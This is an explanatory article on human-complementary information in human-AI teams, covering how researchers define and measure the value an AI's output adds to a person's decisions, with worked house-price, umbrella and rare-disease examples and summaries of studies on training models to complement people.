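# Complementary Information in Human-AI Teams

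## What does it mean for an AI to know something a person does not?

Human-complementary information is information about an outcome that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output contains but a person's own predictions do not. The idea comes from research on people who make decisions with advice from an AI system, such as a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a model's diagnosis or a loan officer who checks a model's estimate of default risk before approving a loan. Such advice can improve a person's decisions only where it adds relevant information that the person's judgement lacked. A doctor who would have given each patient the same diagnosis as the model gains nothing from it, however good the diagnoses are.

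### A house price in three parts

Most of this research concerns prediction tasks. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes a prediction task as consisting of the possible inputs, the possible outcomes and a loss, which is a rule for scoring a prediction against the true outcome. In house valuation, each house is a case and its price is the outcome. A feature is one piece of input about a case, such as the house's age, that a person or a model may use. The error is the true price minus the predicted price. Researchers often score predictions by the square of the error. Squaring prevents predictions that are too high from cancelling out predictions that are too low. It also gives large errors extra weight, so an error of $20,000 counts four times as much as an error of $10,000.

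Suppose that everyone knows the average house price in a town, and that the price of each house differs from the average by a + b + c, where a comes from the size of the house, b from its age and c from the state of its roof. The three parts are independent, so knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Each part has mean zero and variance 1, which means that over many houses it averages zero and its square averages 1, with money measured in some convenient unit. Because the variances are equal, no part matters more than the others.

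A person sees a and b but not c. Nothing they see bears on c, and c averages zero, so their best estimate of the deviation is a + b, which is off by exactly c on every house. If an AI reports c, the person can add it to their estimate and get the true price, but if it reports a + b, they learn nothing new. Real valuations are messier, since features tend to go together and people misjudge the features they do see. But the simple case shows that how much an AI's output tells about the house can differ from how much it adds to what this person already knows.

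### Improving on the person, and beating both

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "augmentation" when a person does better with an AI's advice than without it. For some purposes, that improvement is enough. Complementary performance, which some researchers call "human-AI synergy", is a stricter standard because the human-AI team has to do better than both the human alone and the AI alone. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a condition that the team's loss must be strictly smaller than the smaller of the two individual losses.

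Suppose the AI in the house example reports the whole deviation, a + b + c. A person who copies it goes from frequent errors to none, but the AI would have done just as well alone. If instead the AI has only c and the person has only a and b, they get the price right together, and neither could do so alone. So complementary performance requires each to have information the other lacks, and human-complementary information is only what the AI has and the person lacks.

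The right standard depends on the decision being made. If a hospital will leave the diagnosis to a doctor in any case, it needs to know whether the AI improves the doctor's performance. A company that could automate the task needs to know whether a person adds anything to what the AI can do alone. Much of the published evidence only shows whether people improve with AI. Hemmer and colleagues note that studies in which teams outperform individual people often leave out the comparison with the AI alone. When researchers do make that comparison, the team usually performs worse than the better of the person and the AI, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

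Hemmer and colleagues use 25 invented cases to illustrate how a team could outperform both of its members. The AI gets 13 cases wrong and the human 15, but both fail on only 5. A team that always went with whichever member was right would therefore make 5 mistakes, against 13 for the AI alone. This gain can't be calculated from the two members' totals, because it depends on which cases each gets wrong.

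Complementary performance guarantees little by itself, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. A poor model and an unskilled person can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort the person spent. Nobody can compute the losses until the true outcomes are known, so the definition doesn't help a doctor who must decide whether to follow the model before then.

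### Different inputs and different processing

Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between human and AI predictions to two sources. One is information asymmetry, in which the human and the AI have access to different features of the same case. A model that reads chest X-rays works from the pixels, whereas the radiologist may also have heard from the patient how the illness began. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, mention a doctor who sees the patient in person and notices signs that are hard to encode for a model. The AI can also have information that the human lacks. For example, a driver-assistance system may have readings from lidar, a laser sensor, that are unavailable to the driver.

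In capability asymmetry, the human and the AI see the same features but process them differently. When a radiologist and a model examine the same scan, the model may detect a pattern too faint for the radiologist to notice. The radiologist may do better on an unusual case by drawing on a lifetime of knowledge about how bodies and people work. Capability asymmetries depend on the particular model and may disappear with the next one, but no model can use what the patient told the radiologist until somebody records it.

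In the house example, the person could miss part c in either way, and the error would be the same. The description given to the person may contain nothing about the roof, or it may include a photograph of the roof in which the AI detects damage that the person overlooks.

In experiments, the two asymmetries can be hard to tell apart. Guo and colleagues asked people to value houses from six features, but disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with rescaled values. One of their AI models used all six features. The participants nominally had the same inputs as that model, but they could hardly interpret the two disguised features, while the model had learned from past prices how those features related to a house's value. I would not rely on the label here, because it is clear enough what the participants lacked.

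A difference between a person and a model is useful only if it bears on the outcome that matters. Rastogi and colleagues describe a hospital tool that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care. Its scores differed from what doctors would have judged, partly because cost and need differ, and using the scores led to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. Rastogi and colleagues also criticize many experiments for giving people and models no chance to complement each other, for instance by having untrained online workers do a task that requires expertise. A team's failure in such an experiment is weak evidence about teams in general.

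### Available, extractable and used

An AI's output can contain human-complementary information that nobody benefits from. It helps to distinguish between the information available in the output, what a perfect combiner could extract from it, and what a real person uses. A perfect combiner is an ideal decision-maker who knows how the AI's outputs, the person's judgements and the outcomes are related across cases, and who always makes the best decision given that knowledge.

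Suppose the person estimates a + b and the AI reports a + c as a single number. The AI's number contains information about c that the person's estimate lacks, because it varies with c and the person's estimate does not. How much of c a perfect combiner can recover depends on what else it sees. If it also sees a, it can subtract a from the AI's number to get c exactly, but if it sees only the two estimates, it can recover c only in part. The person in the example does see a and could do the subtraction, but only if they know what went into the AI's number. Otherwise, they might split the difference between the two estimates or keep their own.

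A perfect combiner knows only how reliable each member tends to be in different circumstances, not the correct answer to each case. It therefore can't be sure of siding with the member who is right, and would normally make more than 5 mistakes in the 25 invented cases. Guo et al. and Amin et al. both base their formal measures on an ideal decision-maker of this kind. No real person could do better on average with the same material.

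Amin and colleagues then define the actual benefit of AI advice as what it would add to the human's knowledge under the best possible use, minus a penalty for how the human actually uses it. If the penalty is larger, the person does worse with the advice than without it, even though the advice was informative. In their example, a physician does not realise that the AI's recommendation already accounts for a key test result, and so counts the result twice.

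People can use far less information than could be extracted from an AI's predictions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes (AI-made forgeries). They set at 100% the combined value of the human judgements, a detection model's predictions and seven visible properties of the videos, such as a flickering face. The model's predictions alone provided about 65% of this value, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. When people could see the model's predictions, their judgements provided about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone provided. The percentages depend on which seven properties the researchers chose to label, but the ordering is hard to attribute to that choice.

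### The older work on forecasting

Forecasters faced the same problem decades earlier. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins its history with Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts to get a better one. Wang and colleagues say such combinations succeed partly because each forecast may contain partial information that the others don't fully capture.

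Economists soon had a way to test for this. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) describes conditional efficiency, a notion from the early 1970s. A forecast is conditionally efficient with respect to a second one if the best combination of the two gives the second no weight. Chong and Hendry proposed a related test in 1986. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* explains that a forecast's error is whatever the forecast failed to capture, so the test checks whether a second forecast helps predict that error. In the house example the person's error is c, so an AI passes the test if it reports c but not if it repeats a + b.

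Granger warned in 1989, as Clements recounts, that averaging forecasts differs from pooling the information behind them. If two forecasters share some information and each also has a private piece, the average of their forecasts gives full weight to the shared information but only half weight to each private piece.

In business forecasting, a statistical model extrapolates from past sales, while a manager may know about next month's promotion or a competitor's plans. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) gives both as examples of contextual information. Blattberg and Hoch studied five business forecasting situations in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). In all five, model and manager together beat either one alone, a result that would later be called complementary performance. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports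 their calculation that the managers' forecasts explained, on average, 25% of the variation the models had left unexplained. Armstrong and Collopy reviewed 47 studies and concluded that integrating judgement with statistical methods helps to the extent that the judgement holds relevant information the statistics lack.

In this older work, the person usually supplied the information the machine lacked, but a machine can now do this too. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a large language model takes over the manager's job of revising the statistical forecast using outside evidence.

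## How is complementary information defined and measured?

Chong and Hendry's test can show that a second forecast adds information to the first. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic model also needs to know how much the model could improve its doctors' decisions. Guo and colleagues measure this by comparing the highest payoff an ideal decision-maker could get from the doctors' decisions alone with the highest payoff they could get from those decisions and the model's output together. The difference is the complementary value of the model's output.

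### The best payoff a signal allows

The calculation starts from a decision problem, which consists of an unknown outcome, a set of possible decisions, and a payoff function that scores each decision against the outcome. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the outcome is whether it rains and the decision is whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for taking an umbrella on a dry day, −100 for getting caught in the rain without one, and 0 otherwise.

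A signal is anything the decision-maker could observe before deciding, such as the cloudiness of the sky, the temperature or an AI's forecast. After seeing a signal, the ideal decision-maker works out how likely each outcome is and chooses the decision with the highest expected payoff. The best-use benchmark for a signal V, written R(V), is the ideal decision-maker's average payoff when they see V.

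Suppose that half of all days are cloudy, and that it rains on 50% of cloudy days and 10% of clear ones, so it rains on 30% of days overall. Always taking the umbrella loses an average of 35 a day (70% of 50), while never taking it loses 30 (30% of 100). Without a signal, the ideal decision-maker therefore leaves it at home, and R(no signal) is −30.

If they can see the sky, they take the umbrella on cloudy days, for an average payoff of −25, and leave it at home on clear days, for an average payoff of −10. R(cloudiness) is therefore −17.5, so seeing the sky is worth 12.5 a day. With these payoffs, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above one in three.

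### From signals to complementary value

Let D be the decisions that people made and V a new signal. The complementary value of V over D is

R(D and V together) − R(D).

Guo and colleagues call this the agent-complementary information value, or ACIV. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) called an earlier version of the idea "information gain" in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*. When an AI advises a human, D is the human's decisions and V is the AI's output. Swapping the two gives the value that people add to an AI. Complementary value is never negative, since the ideal decision-maker can always ignore V. It is zero if V has no bearing on the outcome or if D already reflects everything useful in V.

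The measure uses decisions because nobody can list everything a radiologist noticed in a scan. Guo and colleagues argue that any information a person uses must eventually show up as variation in their decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) compares this with economic models of signalling, in which people's actions reveal what they privately know. If someone takes an umbrella on exactly the cloudy days, their decisions carry the same information as the sky. For that person, R(D) is −17.5, and an app that reports cloudiness has no complementary value.

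R(D) is the average payoff an ideal decision-maker could earn by knowing the person's decisions, which may be higher than the person's own. Suppose someone takes the umbrella only on clear days. Their average payoff is −47.5, but an ideal decision-maker who knew this habit would do the opposite of what they do and earn −17.5. The app's complementary value is therefore zero for this person as well, even though following it would raise their average daily payoff by 30. Complementary value measures only what information is missing from someone's decisions, not how well they use the information they have.

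Complementary value also depends on the payoff function. Suppose an AI can divide the cloudy days into those with a 40% chance of rain and those with a 60% chance. Both are above the one-in-three threshold for taking an umbrella, so the person takes one either way and the AI's complementary value is zero. If the task were instead to state the probability of rain, scored by squared error, the same AI would have positive complementary value because it would improve the stated probability on every cloudy day.

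Finally, the value of complementary information depends on whom the AI is helping. Amin and colleagues point out that a model that mainly summarises the X-ray an expert is already reading adds little for that expert, though it may help a non-expert. Pooling people's decisions can also make the AI look more valuable than it is to any of them. If some participants say 60% when they are fairly sure and others say 90%, an ideal decision-maker who sees only the number can't tell how sure a participant is. The pooled decisions then look less informative than each person's decisions are.

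### The house example with algebra

In the house example, the price differs from the average by a + b + c, and the person reports a + b. The payoff is the negative of the squared error. The best prediction from the person's estimate is the estimate itself, which leaves an error of c, so R(D) = −1.

Now the AI reports a + c. The two reports are equally informative and each contains one part that the other lacks, so by symmetry the best combination gives them the same weight, w. The error that remains is

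(a + b + c) − w(a + b) − w(a + c) = (1 − 2w)a + (1 − w)b + (1 − w)c.

Because the parts are independent with variance 1, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients:

(1 − 2w)² + 2(1 − w)² = 3 − 8w + 6w².

This is smallest when w = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. So R(D and V together) is −1/3, and the complementary value of the AI's report is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An AI that repeated a + b would have a complementary value of 0, and one that reported c would have a value of 1.

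The weights add up to more than 1. The best combination counts a at 4/3 of its true size, and b and c at 2/3, because double-counting some of the shared part picks up more of the other two. A simple average of the two reports has the flaw that Granger warned of, and would leave an error of 1/2.

The answer is 2/3 when the three parts follow bell curves, because a weighted sum is then the best possible rule. If each part were instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, a different rule would do better. If the person reported 2, for instance, a and b would both be 1, and the AI's number would then give c exactly. The price would remain uncertain only when both reports were 0, which happens for a quarter of houses. The error would fall to 1/4 and the complementary value would rise to 3/4. The complementary value therefore depends on the whole joint distribution and can't be calculated from correlations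 alone.

Amin and colleagues define essentially the same quantity, which they call the marginal value of AI information and write as v(A|H). It is the smallest expected loss with the human's information H alone, minus the smallest expected loss with H and the AI's signal A. Their definition connects complementary value to two familiar statistical quantities:

- Under squared error, the best estimate is the average outcome given the signals, and the remaining loss is the variance around it. The marginal value is therefore a reduction in variance, here from 1 to 1/3.
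- Under log loss, which scores a probability forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the marginal value is the conditional mutual information between the AI's signal and the outcome. This is the amount by which the AI's signal reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already has H.

In Amin and colleagues' definition, H can be everything the person knows, whereas Guo and colleagues use only the person's decision. The person in the house example knows a separately and can recover c by subtraction, so v(A|H) is 1. A's value over the person's decision is only 2/3, because a can't be recovered from the total a + b.

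### Two signals that are worthless apart

Guo and colleagues give an extreme example of how signals can depend on each other. Two fair coin flips each come out as 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 exactly when they differ, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Someone who sees only one flip has a 50% chance of guessing the outcome, the same as with no information, while someone who sees both is always right.

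Anyone who assessed the flips one at a time would discard both, so Guo and colleagues also use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages what each signal adds over all the orders in which the signals could arrive. If a correct guess scores 1, the first flip to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so each gets credit for 0.25. The method only covers signals the researchers recorded, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. If one flip were missing from the data, the other would still look worthless.

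Amin and colleagues give a less artificial example from medicine, in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients. Using independent evidence, a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is only 6.5%, but after two it is 83.1%. If doctors treat only when the disease is more likely than not, one flag alone never changes a patient's treatment, but two together do. Amin and colleagues also prove that the ratio of an AI's marginal value to its value alone can be any number from zero upwards.

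The coin flips also show a weakness in using decisions as a stand-in for knowledge, because people may have information that doesn't affect their decisions. Suppose the person sees the first flip and the AI reports the second. The first flip is no help by itself, so a sensible person says 50% whatever they saw. The AI's report has a complementary value of zero when measured against those decisions, even though it would be decisive for this person, who has seen the first flip.

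### Estimating the value from records

No one knows the joint distribution of decisions, AI outputs and outcomes in a real hospital, so researchers have to estimate it from past cases. The procedure that Guo and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Collect cases with the person's decision, the AI's output and the true outcome.
2. Fit one statistical predictor that estimates the outcome from the decisions alone, and another that uses the decisions and the AI's output.
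3. For each case, find the decision with the highest expected payoff according to each predictor.
4. Score both decisions against the true outcome, and average the difference in payoff over all cases.

The person must have decided before seeing the AI's output. Otherwise D already contains some of the AI's information, and the procedure measures only the rest. The true outcomes can also be hard to get. A hospital that never biopsied a patient may not know whether the patient had the disease.

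A flexible predictor can memorise its data. If every case has a unique image, the predictor can learn the outcome for each image and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend cross-validation, which means fitting the predictor on some cases and scoring it on others. For images and text, Guo, Ustun and Hullman also group similar inputs into clusters and give the predictor only the cluster. They choose the clustering that gives the highest payoff without a large gap between the cases used for fitting and the held-out cases.

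The choice of predictor can greatly change the estimate. Guo and colleagues estimated how much information a set of chest X-rays contained about heart problems, compared with no information. They got 0.086 with linear regression, 0.108 with gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees) and 0.0757 with a neural network. The highest estimate is 43% above the lowest. The neural network made the best predictions but gave the lowest value. If all three estimates had used the same baseline and test cases, the best predictor would have given the highest value, so something besides predictive skill seems to have affected the estimates.

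Guo and colleagues prove that part of the estimation error is limited when the predictor is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the shortfall in the estimate is at most twice the calibration error. For gradient boosting, this bound is 0.052, about half of the estimate, so it isn't tight.

It is also limited, because the proof compares the estimate only with what one could get by systematically replacing the chosen decisions, for example by switching every "treat" to "don't treat". A predictor that gives every patient the same average risk is perfectly calibrated but finds no information. Low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a predictor has found all the information in the data, so it makes sense to try several predictors.

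The estimate also needs a margin of error. Statisticians have studied differences of the same form as "variable importance", which is how much worse predictions get without a given variable. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) describes how to estimate both the difference and its variance by setting aside one part of the data at a time and fitting the predictor on the rest.

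The usual margin of error fails when the AI adds nothing, which may be the case that interests a buyer most. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023), which concerns predictions of the time until an event, explains that the normal approximation holds when the true importance is not zero. If it is zero, the two predictors come to make the same predictions, and the difference between them no longer follows that approximation. Evaluating the two predictors on separate portions of the data fixes this.

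### The value of a particular output

A complementary value of 2/3 is an average over all houses, but some AI reports are more useful than others. Guo and colleagues define an instance-level version, which is the expected gain across cases where the AI gave a particular output. Despite its name, this is still an average, so the AI's output may make the decision worse in some of those cases.

In the house example, let m be the AI's report, a + c, and assume bell curves again. Without the AI, the squared error is c². Given m, the best guess of c is m/2 and the variance around that guess is 1/2, so c² averages m²/4 + 1/2. With both reports, the average squared error is 1/3 whatever the AI reports. The instance-level value is the difference:

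m²/4 + 1/6.

The AI's output is worth 1/6 if it reports exactly the average price, and 7/6 if it reports a price two units above average. The average of m² is 2, so the average value over all reports is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, as before.

The instance-level version can also show what happens if the decision-maker receives the wrong signal, such as a temperature of 18°C when it is really 21°C. A false signal never has a higher expected value than the true one. Guo and colleagues use such comparisons in ILIV-SHAP, a method that shows people which features give an AI's prediction its complementary value.

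Complementary value can also serve as a training target. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text, such as a radiology report, along with another system's recommendation, such as a risk score from an image model. The language model lists findings from the text, and its reward depends on how much they raise the best attainable payoff above what is attainable with the recommendation alone. It gets no reward for findings that the text doesn't support. If there is nothing useful to add, it gets the full reward for an empty list.

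In one test, the recommendation was an AI-written review of a scientific paper, and the language model searched the human reviews for information that the AI review had missed. The findings helped Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, judge more accurately whether the paper was accepted. This is some evidence that optimising for complementary value produces usable information, though the user here was another AI.

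### When people disagree about the payoff

Doctors may disagree about whether a missed diagnosis is much worse in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues address such disagreements with a definition that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. Under this definition, one signal is more informative than another if it allows at least as high a payoff in every possible decision problem. If one AI's signal meets this standard when compared with another's, people can agree that it is more informative even if they disagree about the payoff.

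Checking every decision problem one by one is impossible, but for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, checking a simple family of payoffs is enough. Each has a threshold probability at which the best decision switches from one action to the other, such as the one-in-three chance of rain in the umbrella example. The best attainable payoff in any other problem is a weighted sum of the payoffs in these simple ones. A signal that is at least as good as another at every threshold between 0 and 1 is therefore at least as good in every problem.

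Guo and colleagues applied this to five image models that predicted heart problems from chest X-rays. They used two blood tests to define the outcome and took the human decisions from radiologists' written reports. They then added each model's predictions to the radiologists' decisions and compared the results at thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer had the highest complementary value at every threshold, and Inception v3 had the lowest, so a hospital could rank these two without first agreeing on how serious a missed diagnosis is. The differences were slight, though, and the ranking could change on a different set of patients.

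Often no AI is best for every payoff. One may be better at ruling a disease out and another at confirming it, in which case the choice between them depends on the payoff. When nobody can determine the payoff, Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest reporting the lowest value across all thresholds. This figure is cautious and can be close to zero even for a signal that is very useful at the thresholds doctors use.

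### What a yes-or-no decision hides

The measure counts only the human information that recorded decisions reveal, so a coarse record makes the AI look better. Suppose the person in the house example knows a + b but is only asked whether the house is worth more or less than average. An ideal decision-maker who sees this answer would guess about 1.13 units above or below average, leaving a squared error of 3 − 4/π, or about 1.73. If an AI reports a + b, the error falls to 1, and the AI gets a complementary value of about 0.73, even though the person already knew a + b. That is higher than the value for the AI that reported a + c when the person's full estimate was recorded.

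The X-ray study has this problem to some degree. Radiologists write detailed reports, but Guo and colleagues used software to reduce them to labels that mark findings as positive, negative or uncertain. All five models added at least 20% of the total information value that the researchers could measure, but some of that information may have been in the full reports, in details that the labels dropped. The radiologists also weren't writing to predict the results of blood tests. In the deepfake experiment, people stated their confidence from 0% to 100%, which preserves much more of their judgement. Where researchers can choose, asking people for probabilities or numerical estimates seems clearly better than asking for a yes or a no.

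### A ceiling, not a forecast

No one can earn more than R(D and V together) on average using only the person's decisions and the AI's output. But a person can improve by more than the complementary value unless further conditions hold. The perverse umbrella owner could gain 30 a day from an app with no complementary value, because they were misusing what they knew. Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that participants in experiments sometimes do worse than someone who knows only how common each outcome is. Such people can also improve by more than the new information is worth. So can a person who knows more than their decision reveals, like the one who can subtract a from the AI's report.

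For most people, the more pressing problem is that they can't reach the ceiling, because they would have to know how the AI's output relates to the outcome to use it in the best way. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study people who don't know this. They assume that a person can easily compare the AI's predictions with their own on many cases but seldom learns the true outcomes. For example, a scientist can ask a language model to predict a thousand experiments but can't run them all. Byun and Wilder prove that if the relationship between the AI's predictions and the outcomes is known, any AI signal that isn't redundant in their model can reduce the expected error. If the relationship is uncertain, it is much harder to find a rule that is guaranteed to help.

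The house example shows why. A second AI could report a + n, where n is pure noise with the same distribution as c. Its reports would have the same spread as the first AI's and agree with the person's estimates just as often, so without true prices the person couldn't tell the two AIs apart. If the person gives their own estimate and the AI's report a weight of 2/3 each, their squared error falls from 1 to 1/3 with the first AI but rises to 5/3 with the second.

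Guo and colleagues also compared complementary value with what people actually gained. They used a public dataset of 34,783 predictions from 1,088 people, who stated their confidence on yes-or-no questions before and after seeing an AI's advice. The last column below divides the reduction in squared error by the complementary value.

| Task | Complementary value | People's error alone | Error with AI advice | Reduction | Reduction as a share of the value |
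|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 | 12% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 37% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that complementary value predicts how much people improve, but the support is weak because they tested only four tasks and the results were mixed. Art and Sarcasm had the two highest complementary values and the two largest improvements. However, complementary value was higher on Census than on Cities, and people improved less than half as much on Census.

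## Why is the most accurate model not always the most useful one?

Accuracy measures how well a model predicts by itself, whereas complementary value depends on what a particular person already knows. The two can differ widely, as the house example shows. Suppose the person can choose between a size-and-age model, which reports a + b, and a roof model, which reports c. House prices have a variance of 3 around the town's average, and a, b and c each contribute 1. The size-and-age model explains two thirds of this variance and leaves an average squared error of 1. The roof model explains one third and leaves an error of 2. Anyone choosing by accuracy on past sales would pick the size-and-age model.

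But the person already sees size and age, so the size-and-age model leaves their error at 1, while the roof model brings it to 0. A roof model that output c plus noise of the same variance would explain only one sixth of the variance in prices, but it would still be the better choice because it would halve the person's error. A roofer who knows only c should choose the size-and-age model, which would bring their error from 2 to 0.

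### Added value and standalone value

The size-and-age model is worth 2 to someone with no other information, and the roof model is worth 1. To the person in the example, the size-and-age model is worth 0 and the roof model is still worth 1. The ratio of added value to standalone value is therefore 0 for the size-and-age model and 1 for the roof model. Amin and colleagues prove that this ratio can be any number from zero upwards, so standalone value alone places no limit on how much a model will add.

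A model with no value on its own can still add a great deal, as in their rare-disease example, where a doctor and an AI flag patients based on independent evidence. Of a million patients, 1,000 have the disease. The AI flags 700 of them, misses the other 300, and wrongly flags 9,990 healthy people, for a total of 10,290 mistakes. A model that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, with only 1,000 mistakes, so an ideal decision-maker who saw only the AI's flags would ignore them.

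The doctor's flags are just as useless alone. But the doctor and the AI both flag the same 490 sick patients and only about 100 of the healthy ones. Treating only these patients leaves about 610 mistakes instead of 1,000. The AI is useless alone, but adding it removes 39% of the errors because its flags come from evidence the doctor doesn't have.

Amin and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of standalone performance can mislead anyone choosing an AI assistant, because a model can score higher by getting better at what its users already know. A house model that improves from reporting a to reporting a + b doubles its standalone value but doesn't help the person in the example. Guo and colleagues also built two house-price models that were equally accurate but added different amounts of value. Neither these examples nor the proof that cases with every ratio exist shows how often accuracy misleads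 in practice.

### Training a model for the team

Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what humans miss. The simplest way is to train the model to predict the person's error instead of the price. In the house example, that error is c. This matters most for a model that can't learn everything. If it could use only one of the three parts, training on prices would not favor c over a or b, but training on the person's errors would.

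Researchers had already built this idea into training several years earlier. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, studied systems that can either answer a question alone or pay to ask a person first. The usual method was to train the most accurate model possible and then work out when it should ask. Wilder and colleagues trained the model and the rule for asking together, to maximise the average of

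q × (payoff with the person's answer − cost of asking) + (1 − q) × (payoff of the model's own answer),

where q is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't. During training, they let q take values in between. When q is close to 1 for some case, the model's own answer hardly affects the total, so training puts little effort into that case and more into the cases the model will have to handle alone.

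The experiments used recorded human answers from two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists working under time pressure gave the human answers, and an expert with unlimited time gave the correct ones.

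Joint training usually reduced the total loss, which combines errors with a penalty for asking a human. In models that explicitly estimated the value of asking, the average reduction on Galaxy Zoo was 39% with a one-layer network and about 9% with two layers. On CAMELYON16, it was 4.5% with one layer and at most 2% with two. The benefit was larger when a missed cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, because the model then had to prioritize which errors to avoid.

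For one class of galaxy, the jointly trained model made more errors than the conventional model when working alone, but fewer when human input was available. The cancer task shows how this can happen. More than 68% of the human errors fell in a region that held 10% of the slides. The conventional model misclassified 29% of the slides in that region, and the jointly trained model misclassified none. But the jointly trained model did worse than the conventional one in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The task had only 127 slides, so the region with most of the human errors contained about 13, and the improvement there amounts to a handful of slides. Not all of the differences on this task were statistically significant.

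The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most 100 units in a hidden layer. The gains shrank as the networks grew, so I would not expect a modern model to benefit as much from having its capacity redirected this way. But greater capacity doesn't make up for information the model never receives.

In Wilder and colleagues' system, the machine decides when to involve the person. More often, the person sees the model's advice and decides whether to rely on it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem unaided. In the main setting, a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and solving the problem subtracts 0.5 for time and effort. The person always solves it correctly, so solving scores 0.5. Accepting a recommendation that has probability p of being right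 scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is at least 0.5 only if p is at least 0.75, so the person ignores advice given with less than 75% confidence.

Accuracy below the threshold therefore adds nothing to the team's result. Suppose one model is right 74% of the time on every case and reports its confidence correctly, so the person never accepts its advice and the team earns 0.5 per case. Another model is right 94% of the time on half the cases and guesses on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 72%. The person accepts its advice on the first half, earning 0.88 per case, and solves the rest alone, earning 0.5. The team averages 0.69 per case with this second model, even though it is less accurate.

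Bansal and colleagues trained models directly on the team's expected payoff and compared them with conventionally trained models. On an artificial dataset they designed to show the effect, a linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's expected payoff rose from 0.52 to just over 0.6. Expected payoff also rose in most of the other tests. On a credit-risk dataset, the conventionally trained model was 73% accurate, but the team did worse with it than the person would have done alone. The retrained model had low confidence in every case, so the person never relied on it, and the team's payoff rose to 0.5, the same as the person's payoff alone.

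Accuracy and team payoff can diverge, but the experiments by Bansal and colleagues don't show that training for the team's payoff helps in practice. They calculated expected payoff from the probability the model gave to the true answer, so a model could score higher by becoming more confident in answers it already got right, even if nobody's decision changed. When they counted the payoffs of the actual decisions, retraining made the team worse off on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They also searched exhaustively through simple models with two features and found some with better actual payoffs, but on the real data the largest gain in testing was 0.007. All of these experiments used an equation to represent the person.

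### Recommendations that only some people follow

Choosing the AI with the highest complementary value is not enough either, because people may not use what it adds. In the four tasks that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people gained only 12% to 37% of the complementary value. A designer therefore has to consider which recommendations will change people's decisions, and whether those changes will be improvements.

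McLaughlin and Spiess (2024, revised November 2026), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat a recommendation as a nudge, borrowing the idea of an instrumental variable from economics. If researchers randomly invite people to a training course, some attend because of the invitation, some would have attended anyway, and others stay at home regardless. The invitation can affect later earnings only by changing who attends. In the same way, a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decisions it changes.

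McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, so each person either complies with it or ignores it and makes their own decision. The algorithm can also send no recommendation, which again leaves the decision to the person. In a hiring task, a recommendation to hire makes a difference only for applicants whom the manager would reject without it but hire with it. The recommendation should therefore depend on how good those applicants are. A conventional algorithm instead bases it on all applicants with the same features, including many whom the manager would have hired anyway.

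They tested this in an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions. Every applicant was either good or bad, depending on the role they applied for and their personality type. Participants saw only the role, and the algorithm used only the personality type. While deciding, participants could look at a chart of the whole applicant pool and a description of how the algorithm made its recommendations. The reported figures imply the following pool, which has two Engineering applicants, two Sales applicants and one Communications applicant of each personality type.

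| Type | Engineering (2) | Sales (2) | Communications (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | bad | bad |
| B | good | good | bad |
| C | good | good | bad |
| D | good | good | good |
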